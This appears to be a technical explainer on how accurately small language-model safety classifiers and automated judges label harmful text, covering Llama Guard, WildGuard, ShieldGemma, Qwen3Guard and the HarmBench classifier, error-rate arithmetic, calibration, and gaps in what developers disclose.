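# How accurate 7B to 13B language models are as safety classifiers, and why the error rates of automated evaluators are seldom published

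## How a language model labels text as safe or unsafe, and how its errors are measured

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless under a stated policy. Companies that run chat assistants use them to stop dangerous requests and replies, and researchers use them to count how often a model gives a harmful answer in a test. Since 2023, many safety classifiers have been language models. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) for this job. Several of the best-known open guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard, have roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which is small by current standards.

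A judge is any automated system that scores another model's replies in an evaluation. It can be a guard model, a large general-purpose model with a suitable prompt, or a list of refusal phrases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to make it misbehave. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge scores the tested model's reply as compliant. To score replies, 39 papers used specified classifiers, most often Llama Guard, 35 used prompted language models, and 13 used human annotators. Many papers combined methods. The review covers only self-described red-teaming work from major venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

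A judge's mistakes affect the published rate of harmful replies. The size of the effect depends on how often the judge labels safe replies as harmful, how often it labels harmful replies as safe, and what share of the replies are actually harmful.

### From text to label

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) describes a design that many later guard models resemble. The prompt contains, in order, an instruction to check either the user's messages or the assistant's, a policy, the conversation, and the required output format. The policy is a numbered list of harm categories, with a plain description of what each one forbids and allows. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the answer is "unsafe", list the violated categories on the second.

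A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the whole verdict sits in the first token of the output. To turn it into a probability, one takes the logits of the two label tokens, ignores all the others, and renormalises:

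$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If the logit for "unsafe" is 2.0 and the logit for "safe" is 0.5, the probability of "unsafe", counting only these two labels, is 7.39 / (1.65 + 7.39), or about 0.82. The text is labeled unsafe if this probability reaches a threshold. Having the model write the more likely label is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5, but an operator can choose a different one. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform that lets operators change the threshold through a sensitivity setting. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

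Other guard models differ more in the wording of their prompts than in how they work. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard test of resistance to attacks, outputs "yes" or "no" depending on whether a reply is an instance of a named harmful behaviour; *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reprints its prompt. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) checks for one type of harm at a time, compares the "Yes" and "No" tokens, and takes the highest probability over all harm types as the overall score. *TWGuard* (2026) uses the first token's ordinary probability without the renormalisation, which makes little difference as long as the model gives almost no weight to tokens other than the two labels.

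Some guards begin their output with a line such as "Safety: Safe", where the first token is always the same and so doesn't indicate the verdict. *OpenGuardrails* argues that one cannot set a threshold on such a model's first-token logits. That is true, but a threshold on the probabilities at the label's position may still work. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) derived scores for Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter guard with three possible labels, from the probabilities of each label's first token. They had more trouble with models that write out their reasoning before the verdict. By the time such a model reaches its label, the probability tends to be very near 0 or 1, so moving the threshold gives the operator little control.

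### Prompts and responses, filters and judges

Prompt classification is labelling the user's request, and response classification is labelling the model's reply. The two labels can differ, as when a model refuses a harmful request and its reply is harmless. The Llama Guard paper gives an example of a harmful reply to a harmless question, in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard is a single model trained for both tasks, and changing its instruction switches between them.

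A response classifier normally takes the request as context, and leaving it out can cause errors. Wan and colleagues ran OpenAI's Moderation service on replies alone. It flagged 34 answers from one Llama 3 model that human labelers had not marked as harmful. A phrase-matching test classed 32 of those as refusals, mostly to help with bombs or weapons. An error rate measured on prompts is therefore a poor guide to the same model's error rate on responses.

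A classifier's errors have different effects depending on whether it is used as a live filter or as a judge. A live filter checks text during a conversation. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that can score text token by token while the assistant is still writing, and pass only flagged content to a separate guard that reasons through the case in more detail. In a live filter, a false alarm blocks a legitimate question, and a miss lets something dangerous through. A judge labels answers after they are written. In *HarmBench* (2024), an attack method generates test prompts, the target model answers them, and the classifier labels every answer. The share labeled as successful attacks is the attack success rate. People use this rate to compare models, and nobody acts on a single label.

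Filters and judges may also apply different standards. Llama Guard's policy concerns whether text is unsafe, while HarmBench's criteria concern whether the model carried out, or clearly tried to carry out, the specific request, so a buggy keylogger script still counts as a success. Researchers who use a guard model built for filtering as a judge also adopt the filter's standard, which may not suit their experiment.

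### Why models of this size

Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard on the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, which has 7 billion parameters, mainly because it would be easier and potentially cheaper to run. The computation needed to process a token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in use, and a guard model writes very few tokens. Ovalle and colleagues reported that Qwen3Guard wrote an average of 12 tokens per item and needed about 27 trillion arithmetic operations, while Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that reasons before it answers, wrote 766 tokens and needed about 140 trillion. Delay matters as much as cost in a live filter, so *ShieldGemma* suggests smaller models for filtering and larger ones for judging.

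Researchers also chose these models because the weights can be downloaded, which lets them run a model without paying for a service that limits their requests and keep the exact version they used. *HarmBench* rejected GPT-4 as the final judge in favor of a "lightweight, static metric", a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on GPT-4's labels. It notes that closed models "can change under the hood without warning". *JudgeArena* (2026), a toolkit for running judges reproducibly, still lists such changes among the problems that record-keeping cannot fix. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares replacing a judge to changing a measuring instrument. A new judge may rank items in a different order, and then no constant correction will recover the earlier scores. That study fixed the version of each open judge with a revision hash, which identifies the exact files.

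Freezing a judge model makes its errors repeatable, which is useful, but does not reduce them. The case for using 7B to 13B models to save computation has also weakened. The classifier that Ovalle and colleagues released in November 2026 has 28.7 billion parameters but activates only 3.2 billion for each token, generates no text, and needs about a third of Qwen3Guard's computation per item.

### Counting the errors

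Researchers measure a classifier's errors by comparing its labels with reference labels, usually from people, that stand in for the truth. The comparison gives four counts, which form a table called the confusion matrix. For example, suppose 2% of 10,000 replies are harmful, a share called the prevalence, and the classifier misses 10% of the harmful replies and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones.

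| | Classifier: harmful | Classifier: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 180 hits | 20 misses | 200 |
| Truly harmless | 490 false alarms | 9,310 correct passes | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 replies, of which 200 are truly harmful, and it misses 20 of the harmful replies and flags 490 harmless ones. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful replies it misses, which is 20/200, or 10%. Recall is the share of harmful replies it catches, which is 90%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless replies it flags, which is 490/9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, which is 180/670, or 27%. Nearly three of every four flags are wrong, although the classifier flags only one harmless reply in twenty, because there are 49 harmless replies for every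 harmful one.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 94.9%. This is lower than the 98% that a classifier would score by labeling everything safe.

The reported harmful rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%. With prevalence $\pi$, miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{reported rate} = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f$$

and anyone who knows $m$ and $f$ for the data at hand can solve this for $\pi$. The distortion affects comparisons too. If a developer halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 6.7% to 5.85%, and most of the improvement would be invisible. At high prevalence the bias runs the other way, because misses come to outnumber false alarms. For this classifier the two balance when a third of the replies are harmful.

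Two summary measures try to do better than accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

It ignores the correct passes, so a flood of easy harmless items cannot inflate it. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

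Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both labellers kept their overall proportions but assigned labels independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.916, so an observed agreement of 0.949 gives a kappa of only 0.40. The rule that labels everything safe has a kappa of 0.

Both measures still depend on prevalence. The same classifier, with the same two error rates, looks very different on a test set that is half harmful:

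| Measure | 2% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| Precision | 27% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Reported harmful rate | 6.7% | 47.5% |

A judge with an F1 of 0.92 on a balanced benchmark can therefore give a harmful rate three times the true one for a model that rarely produces harmful text. The judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate do not depend on prevalence as long as the harmful and harmless items are similar in kind to those used for validation. If the items differ in kind, which is one form of distribution shift, these rates can change.

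Real counts show the same effects when few replies are harmful. Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack. The study's first author had labelled 48 of the replies (4.6%) as harmful. The table shows four of the judges, with accuracies and reported rates calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Misses (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Accuracy | Reported rate | Kappa |
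|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 3 | 20 | 97.8% | 6.3% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier (13B) | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 3.2% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 rating, no stated criteria | 16 | 16 | 96.9% | 4.6% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 5.6% | 0.21 |

Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier are almost equally accurate, yet one labels about twice as many replies harmful as the other. The GPT-4o judge misses a third of the harmful replies but still gets the overall rate exactly right, because its 16 false alarms cancel its 16 misses. These errors may not cancel when it judges another model's replies. OpenAI Moderation is less accurate than labelling every reply harmless, which would have scored 95.4%.

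These counts depend on one annotator's judgment of what is harmful. The HarmBench classifier's misses on the Llama 3 model were mostly replies to requests for misinformation, where harm is hard to judge. Wan and colleagues also omitted the list of hazard categories from Llama Guard 3's prompt. They treat their labels as a reference point rather than ground truth, and reference labels are seldom more certain than this. Ovalle and colleagues used a panel of language models to label much of their training data. When they checked the panel against the majority vote of three human annotators, it agreed on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

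These figures all describe a classifier at one threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that the F1 scores of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B were highest at a threshold near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so results at the usual threshold of 0.5 understated how well both models could perform. Some developers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. AUPRC is a fair way to compare models, but it does not give the error rates at the single threshold a judge uses in an actual evaluation.

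### Two meanings of "calibration"

People who say they calibrated a judge often mean that they compared its labels with those of human annotators on the same items. This is more precisely called human-label validation, and it naturally produces a confusion matrix. In statistics and machine learning, calibration usually refers to whether a classifier's stated probability matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct.

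The usual measure of confidence calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For a safe/unsafe label, confidence is the probability of whichever label the model chose, so it runs from 0.5 to 1. One sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

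Suppose a guard labels 100 replies. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 and it gets 51 right, an accuracy of 0.85. On the other 40, its average confidence is 0.70 and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%. Because the formula uses absolute values, the ECE doesn't show whether the guard was overconfident or underconfident. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, shows the direction of the error.

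A classifier can be well calibrated and still fail validation against human labels, or the reverse. A model that labels all of the 10,000 replies safe with a confidence of 0.98 is right 98% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but it misses every unsafe reply. If another model labels every reply correctly but with a confidence of only 0.6, validation against human labels would show no errors, while its ECE would be 40%.

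A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still miss many harmful items. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, but the highest miss rate, 54%. Its calibration error was 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse pattern for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model, which reached an F1 of 92.8% on prompts written to defeat safety training but had an ECE of 34.9%.

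Correcting overconfidence and correcting wrong labels also require different methods. Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence, divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out data. A constant above 1 moves every probability toward 0.5, but none crosses it. When Hu applied temperature scaling, calibration error fell by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0, depending on the model, but no labels changed, and OLMo-2-7B still missed 54% of the harmful items.

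## Llama Guard and its successors: what developers report about their own classifiers

Developers usually publish accuracy figures when they release a guard model, either in a paper or in a model card, the documentation page that comes with a downloadable model. These may be the only error rates available to a researcher who wants to use the model as a judge. The figures are each developer's claims at release, mostly from tests it chose itself, and they don't provide a current ranking of the models.

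### Meta's four versions

To train and test the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness and had one of Meta's internal Llama models write replies, some cooperating and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled the prompt and the reply in each of 13,997 pairs under Llama Guard's six-category policy. A random quarter of the pairs, about 3,500, became the test set.

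Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.945 on prompts and 0.953 on responses, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. An appendix to the paper gives precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5. For responses these were 0.900 and 0.867, a miss rate of 13%. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, but its other figures allow an estimate. About 53% of the labelled responses were unsafe. If the quarter of the data used for testing has the same proportion, 1,000 test responses would include 532 unsafe ones, and the model would catch 461 of them. At a precision of 0.900, it would also flag about 51 of the 468 safe responses, or 11%. On this estimate, both error rates were above 10% despite an AUPRC above 0.95.

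Some of the category figures are based on very little data. Only 96 of the labelled replies involved self-harm, and about 24 of those were in the test set, so classifying one more of them correctly would have raised the reported recall of 0.75 by about four points. Inan and colleagues do not report how many people labelled each pair or how often the labellers agreed.

Llama Guard 2 followed in April 2024, with 8 billion parameters and 11 harm categories. In its model card, Meta reported an F1 of 0.915, an AUPRC of 0.974 and a false-alarm rate of 4.0% at a threshold of 0.5. The test set combined held-out samples from the earlier data and from newer safety data. Meta gave neither its size nor the share of harmful items, which is needed to calculate the overall miss rate. If half the items were harmful, the published F1 and false-alarm rate would imply that the model missed 12% of them; if 30%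 were, it missed 8%. The card breaks down both error rates by category for responses, which is more than most developers offer. Miss rates ranged from 4% for violent crimes to 28% for self-harm, so the overall score is a poor guide for a researcher studying self-harm replies.

The third version, also from 2024, has the most complete figures of the series. For English responses, Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reports a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.931 and a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. These figures imply that about 43% of the test items were harmful, so a reader can reconstruct the confusion matrix in proportions but not in counts. Meta also reports that the miss rate on responses rose to 19.5% in the multilingual test, and that the false-alarm rate reached 17.6% on conversations that involve tools such as web search. The card again omits the size of the test set and the identity of the labellers.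 It also gives new results for Llama Guard 2, whose F1 fell from 0.915 to 0.877 and whose false-alarm rate doubled to 8.1% because Meta had changed the test.

A much larger shift of this kind came in 2025. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports a recall of 69% on English responses, a false-alarm rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% for the new model. It also lists the changes from Llama Guard 3 on the same test, and subtracting them gives the older model a recall of 65%, a false-alarm rate of 14% and an F1 of 53%. Llama Guard 3's own card had reported 93%, 4% and 94%.

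Part of the difference comes from averaging. The 2025 figures weight 13 harm categories equally, so a rare category with many misses counts as much as a common one with few. For Llama Guard 2, the plain average of the category miss rates is 18%, while the overall miss rate was probably nearer 10%. Weighting alone can hardly explain a rise from 7% to 35%, though, and the new items were probably harder as well. Meta does not explain the gap. In the seven supported languages other than English, the newest version's average recall was only 43%, two points below Llama Guard 3's, so it missed more than half of the harmful replies.

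### WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard

Several other organisations have released guard models of about this size, including IBM, whose Granite Guardian has 8 billion parameters. *SafePyramid* (2026), a later benchmark for guard models, cites Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, has the best-documented human labelling. To build its test set, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, hired crowdworkers who had first matched the researchers' own labels at least 80% of the time. For each prompt-response pair, three of them judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. The paper reprints their instructions and reports their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators. It was 0.55 for prompts, 0.50 for responses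 and 0.72 for refusals. The researchers took the majority label, dropped items without one, and inspected by hand the items where GPT-4 disagreed with it. A kappa of 0.50 shows only moderate agreement, so some of the classifier's apparent errors are cases on which people also disagree.

The WildGuard paper describes its test as 5,299 items, counting up to three labels for each of about 1,750 prompt-response pairs. WildGuard's F1 was 88.9% on prompts and 75.4% on responses, compared with 87.9% and 77.3% for GPT-4. Rao and colleagues published no other measure of harm classification, and F1 alone doesn't show whether a classifier overestimates or underestimates the rate of harm. Of the 1,766 labelled responses, 299 were harmful. A classifier that missed 25% of those and raised false alarms on 5% of the rest would have an F1 of about 75%, and so would one that missed 10% and raised false alarms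 on 10%. The first would flag 16.8% of responses as harmful, almost exactly the true 16.9%, while the second would flag 23.5%.

Another reason to treat WildGuard's average F1 of 86.1% on five public prompt benchmarks with care is that two of the five contain no harmless prompts, so a model that flagged everything would score 100% on them. On the other three, WildGuard's average works out at 77.4%, still ahead of GPT-4's 74.4%.

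Google's team tested *ShieldGemma* on 4,500 items set aside from a mostly synthetic pool of 15,000. Three raters labelled each item by majority vote, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. The 9-billion-parameter version reached an "optimal F1" of 0.828 on prompts and 0.753 on responses, which is the F1 at whichever threshold gave the best score on the test set. The paper doesn't state that threshold. A user with unlabelled data cannot tune the threshold this way and should expect a somewhat lower score. The method also favours ShieldGemma in comparisons with WildGuard, whose F1 was calculated from its plain labels, with no threshold to adjust. ShieldGemma's reported lead over WildGuard averages 4.3 points across two public benchmarks. It scored 10 points higher on OpenAI's moderation dataset and slightly lower on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts.

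A similar choice raises the headline figure in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team. Users can count the model's third label, "controversial", as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The average F1 of 90.0% on English prompts uses whichever mode scored higher on each of seven benchmarks. The report discloses this, but an evaluator has to choose a mode before knowing the answers. In either fixed mode, the 8-billion-parameter version averages about 86%, just below the 87.0% of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, an earlier guard model. The choice hardly matters on English responses, where strict mode alone averages 83.6%, well ahead of WildGuard's 79.9%. The report's scores for ShieldGemma on ToxicChat and OpenAI's dataset exactly match Google's tuned results, so its comparison probably mixes tuned and untuned scores.

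The Qwen Team's report also shows how much two judges can differ on the same replies. The researchers trained a small chat model to be safer, using Qwen3Guard to supply the reward. They measured the result with other judges so that the model could not gain by exploiting Qwen3Guard's errors. Before training, WildGuard rated 64.7% of the model's replies safe, while Qwen3-235B, a prompted general-purpose model, rated 47.5% safe. After training that balanced safety with helpfulness, the figures were 98.1% and 86.5%. Qwen3-235B therefore rated about seven times as many replies unsafe as WildGuard did (13.5% against 1.9%). The results include no human labels to show which judge was more accurate.

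OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a larger and more recent design. It reasons through a policy supplied by the user before giving a label, and its smaller version has 20 billion parameters. The main result in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) is a "multi-policy accuracy" of 43.6% on an internal test of unstated size. A text counts as correct only if the model's labels match the reference labels under every policy in the prompt. The score is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not say how many policies were in the prompt. If errors under different policies were independent, 43.6% would mean 81% accuracy per policy with four policies, or 92% with ten.

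The 20-billion-parameter version had F1 scores of 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 79.9% on ToxicChat, both public. OpenAI reported that an unreleased internal classifier did better on two of the three tests, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat a model that reasons from the policy alone.

### Why a developer's own test flatters its model

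The first Llama Guard had an F1 of 88.4% on responses in Meta's own test, but Rao and colleagues measured 50.5% on WildGuard's test. Part of the gap arises because WildGuard's test is harder. Almost half of its prompts are adversarial, meaning they disguise their purpose or imitate prompts that do. Much of the rest is probably because a guard model has more in common with its developer's test than with other tests.

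The most obvious thing a developer's classifier and test set share is the policy. When Meta tested the first Llama Guard on the 11 categories of its successor, F1 dropped to 0.665 although the false-alarm rate was only 2.7%, so the loss came from misses. Meta attributed this to the model having been built for six categories. The Qwen Team's in-house set on politically sensitive topics is a more extreme case. On its Chinese prompts, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 88.6% in strict mode, compared with 19.8% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for WildGuard. Since 61% of the prompts were harmful by Qwen's policy, flagging every one would have scored 76%. The other models scored low because their policies permit most of this material, so the results are little evidence of how well they apply those policies.

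A classifier can score poorly on a dataset that defines harm differently than its developer does, and training on the dataset's own labels can close the gap. BeaverTails, a public dataset, has a lower threshold for harm than Meta does, and Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.736 on it. After Meta trained the model further on BeaverTails examples, its score rose to 0.852, matching a competing model already trained on that data. Meta left competing models out of the Llama Guard 4 model card because their policies differ from its own. That is a fair reason not to rank them, but the comparisons might have shown how much a difference in policy can affect scores.

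Annotators also interpret vague policy rules in their own way. The same red team labelled Llama Guard's training and test data, and ShieldGemma's training and test labels came from the same rating process. If the labellers consistently read a vague rule strictly, the model learns the strict reading and is scored as correct for applying it. WildGuard's developers mostly avoided this overlap, because GPT-4 supplied much of the training labelling and crowdworkers labelled the test set.

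Rao and colleagues generated their test prompts by the same process as most of their training prompts, which probably raised their scores on that test. When they removed the synthetic adversarial prompts from training, F1 on the test's adversarial prompts fell by 8.4 points, while the average on public benchmarks fell by 1.5. *ShieldGemma* also acknowledges that its training and test data were similar, which gave it an advantage over GPT-4.

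Public benchmarks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Anthropic prompts used in Llama Guard's data were also used to train WildGuard and ShieldGemma and to build BeaverTails. Meta found that its training set for Llama Guard 2 overlapped with the BeaverTails test set and made new splits to prevent leakage. Few outsiders could have checked for this overlap. Even a little training data from the right source can raise a benchmark score. Real user conversations made up only about 2% of WildGuard's training set, but leaving them out lowered its F1 on ToxicChat from 70.8% to 60.5%.

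A developer's test can also be harder than ordinary use. Google's team chose most of ShieldGemma's test items because an earlier model's predictions on them were uncertain, and adversarial prompts are more common in WildGuard's test than in everyday conversation. Such scores may understate how well a model classifies ordinary text, so readers cannot correct a developer's figures by subtracting a fixed amount.

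### What the release documents disclose

The table covers the main tests in each release. "Item-level outputs" are the classifier's labels or scores for each test item, which anyone could use to compute the missing error rates.

| Model | Test items | Human or model labels | Annotator agreement | Miss and false-alarm rates given separately | Threshold stated | ECE | Item-level outputs released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
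| Llama Guard (7B) | About 3,500 pairs | Human, in-house | No | Miss rate only, through recall | 0.5 | No | No |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | Not given | Not stated for the full set | No | False-alarm rate overall; both by category | 0.5 | No | No |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Not given | Not stated | No | Both | No | No | No |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Not given | Not stated | No | Both, averaged over categories | No | No | No |
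| WildGuard (7B) | About 1,750 pairs | Human, three per pair | Yes | No | No | No | Test items and human labels only |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 4,500 | Human, three per item | No | No | Tuned to each test, value not given | No | No |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | Mostly public benchmarks | Mostly human | Not for its own sets | Precision and recall plotted for four datasets | Strict and loose modes | Not with the main results | One of its own test sets |
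| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Not given for the internal test | Not stated | No | No | No | No | No |

Developers usually publish an F1 or AUPRC score and compare it with those of other models. Those who describe how their test data was labelled used human labellers. Half of the releases omit the size of the main internal test set, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the scores.

Only the model cards for Llama Guard 3 and 4 give both overall error rates, but Meta did not describe the labels behind them. The Allen Institute's WildGuard paper documents its labels and is the only source to report how well its annotators agreed, but it does not give the error rates. Outsiders can measure WildGuard's error rates themselves, because the model and its test set can both be downloaded. Meta's labels are harder to examine because its test sets are internal. None of the eight sets of main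 results includes an expected calibration error (ECE).

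## The HarmBench 13B classifier and the 300 replies used to compare judges

Researchers at the University of Illinois, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and other institutions built the HarmBench classifier to judge replies, whereas Meta, Google and Alibaba built their guard models mainly to filter conversations. *HarmBench* has 510 harmful requests, and its developers used them to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models, which produced far more replies than people could label by hand. The 13-billion-parameter classifier scores replies to 200 standard requests, which stand alone, and 100 contextual ones, which come with background material, such as a profile of a voter whom the model is asked to mislead about an election. Another 100 requests ask for copyrighted text, and for these a program checks whether the reply reproduces the original. The other 110 involve images.

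### Training on GPT-4's labels

The researchers spent several months writing rules for what counts as a success. A reply must be an unambiguous example of the requested behaviour, so it does not count if it merely discusses the behaviour or is harmful in some other way. The model card, CAIS's *HarmBench Llama 2 13b cls*, reprints the two prompts that contain these rules. The prompt for contextual requests lists seven rules, including one that a clear attempt counts. The prompt for standard requests lists four and omits that one, so the classifier presumably had to learn it from its training labels.

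The labels used to train the HarmBench classifier came from GPT-4. People first labelled about 600 replies, and the researchers adjusted their GPT-4 prompts until its labels agreed well with the human ones. They then trained Llama 2 13B in 15 rounds. In each round they collected 10,000 to 15,000 replies from 10 to 20 chat models and had both GPT-4 and the current classifier label them. They added only the replies on which the two disagreed to the training set, then trained a fresh copy of Llama 2 on the whole set with GPT-4's labels. This method, a form of distillation, concentrates training on the cases that the small model gets wrong. It also passes on GPT-4's mistakes, because people never checked the training labels one by one.

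### The 600 validation replies

*HarmBench* reports how often six judges agreed with the human labels:

| Judge | Standard requests | Contextual requests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (13B) | 94.53% | 90.5% | 93.19% |
| GPT-4, with a prompt from an earlier paper | 89.8% | 85.5% | 88.37% |
| GPTFuzz, a small fine-tuned classifier | 77.36% | 71.5% | 75.42% |
| AdvBench's list of refusal phrases | 71.14% | 67.5% | 69.93% |
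| Llama Guard (7B) | 68.41% | 64.0% | 66.94% |
| ChatGLM, a prompted chat model | 65.67% | 62.5% | 64.29% |

The percentages fit 402 standard and 200 contextual replies, on which the classifier made 41 errors in total.

The other judges in the comparison were at a disadvantage. GPT-4 ran with a prompt written for a different project, and the paper gives no agreement figure for the GPT-4 prompts the researchers tuned on these labels. Llama Guard applies a filter's standard of harm rather than HarmBench's. In a separate test, the researchers paired requests with harmful answers to other requests, which HarmBench's rules count as failures. Llama Guard labelled 72.8% of these pairs correctly, and the HarmBench classifier 93.4%. Some of the gap in the table therefore comes from different definitions of success.

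The validation set was not fully independent of the classifier either. The researchers had used it to tune the GPT-4 prompts that produced the training labels and to track accuracy from round to round. This probably inflated the reported accuracy only slightly, since a few adjusted prompts can't encode 600 answers. More importantly, the paper gives neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. Its appendix contains the words "Inter-annotator agreement" but no figure for it.

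CAIS did release the labelled replies, so others can fill in the error rates. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran the classifier on the public file, which has 596 replies with three human labels each, and took the majority label as the truth. Precision was 0.835 and recall 0.974. These figures imply the following counts:

| | Classifier: harmful | Classifier: harmless |
|---|---|---|
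| Harmful by majority label | 263 | 7 |
| Harmless by majority label | 52 | 274 |

The classifier's miss rate is 2.6% and its false-alarm rate is 16%. On these replies it would give a success rate of 52.9%, compared with 45.3% from the human labels.

Gao's run had 59 errors, 18 more than the original paper reported on a slightly larger set. Gao used a compressed version of the model to save memory, but its labels matched those stored in the file on 98.7% of replies, so compression can account for at most about eight of the extra errors. Neither paper explains the rest.

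### Why the miss rate looks so low

The 2.6% miss rate depends a good deal on how the researchers picked the replies. They drew them from all the models and attacks in the study, taking one reply that their classifier had labelled harmful for each one it had labelled harmless. The resulting set is varied, and Gao's counts (315 flagged, 281 passed) are close to the expected even split. But in a real test the classifier may pass ten or thirty times as many replies as it flags, so even a small share of harmful replies among those it passes can raise the miss rate.

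If the classifier flags 100 of 1,000 replies and the validation figures carry over, about 83 of the flagged replies are harmful. About 22 of the 900 replies it passes are also harmful, based on the 2.5% rate in the validation set (7 of 281). The classifier therefore misses about 22 of 105 harmful replies, a miss rate of 21%. The false-alarm rate moves the other way, to about 2%.

The counts from Wan and colleagues fit this pattern closely. In their data, 82% of the replies the classifier flagged were harmful (27 of 33), compared with 83% in the validation set. Of the replies it passed, 2.1% were harmful (21 of 1,007), compared with 2.5% in the validation set. Yet the classifier missed 44% of the harmful replies in their data (21 of 48) and only 2.6% in the validation set. The close match in the first two measures may be partly luck, because the two sets differ in their models, attacks and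 annotators. Still, an evaluator who applies the validation set's 2.6% miss rate to a model that rarely complies could underestimate the misses by a large factor.

### How the classifier became a standard judge

The classifier came with a benchmark that already included results for dozens of models and attacks, so researchers who wanted comparable results had a reason to use the same judge. It was also free to download, and no other open judge in the paper's comparison agreed with people nearly as often. CAIS's *HarmBench Classifiers* (2024) listed about 155,000 downloads of the 13B model. A 7B version, which CAIS provides so that attack developers do not optimise against the final judge, had about 5,000. A Stanford database stores *HarmBench* results for about 29 models under 16 attack methods, and the 13B classifier provides one of the two scores for every reply.

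The HarmBench 13B classifier is still well regarded. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) repeats the HarmBench developers' claim that it agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of attacks and defences, reports a less flattering result. Measured against the authors' own labels for a sample of replies, the classifier had an accuracy of 82.0% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. This was still the best result among the judges compared. ShieldLM, another fine-tuned judge, reached 69.4% and 0.34.

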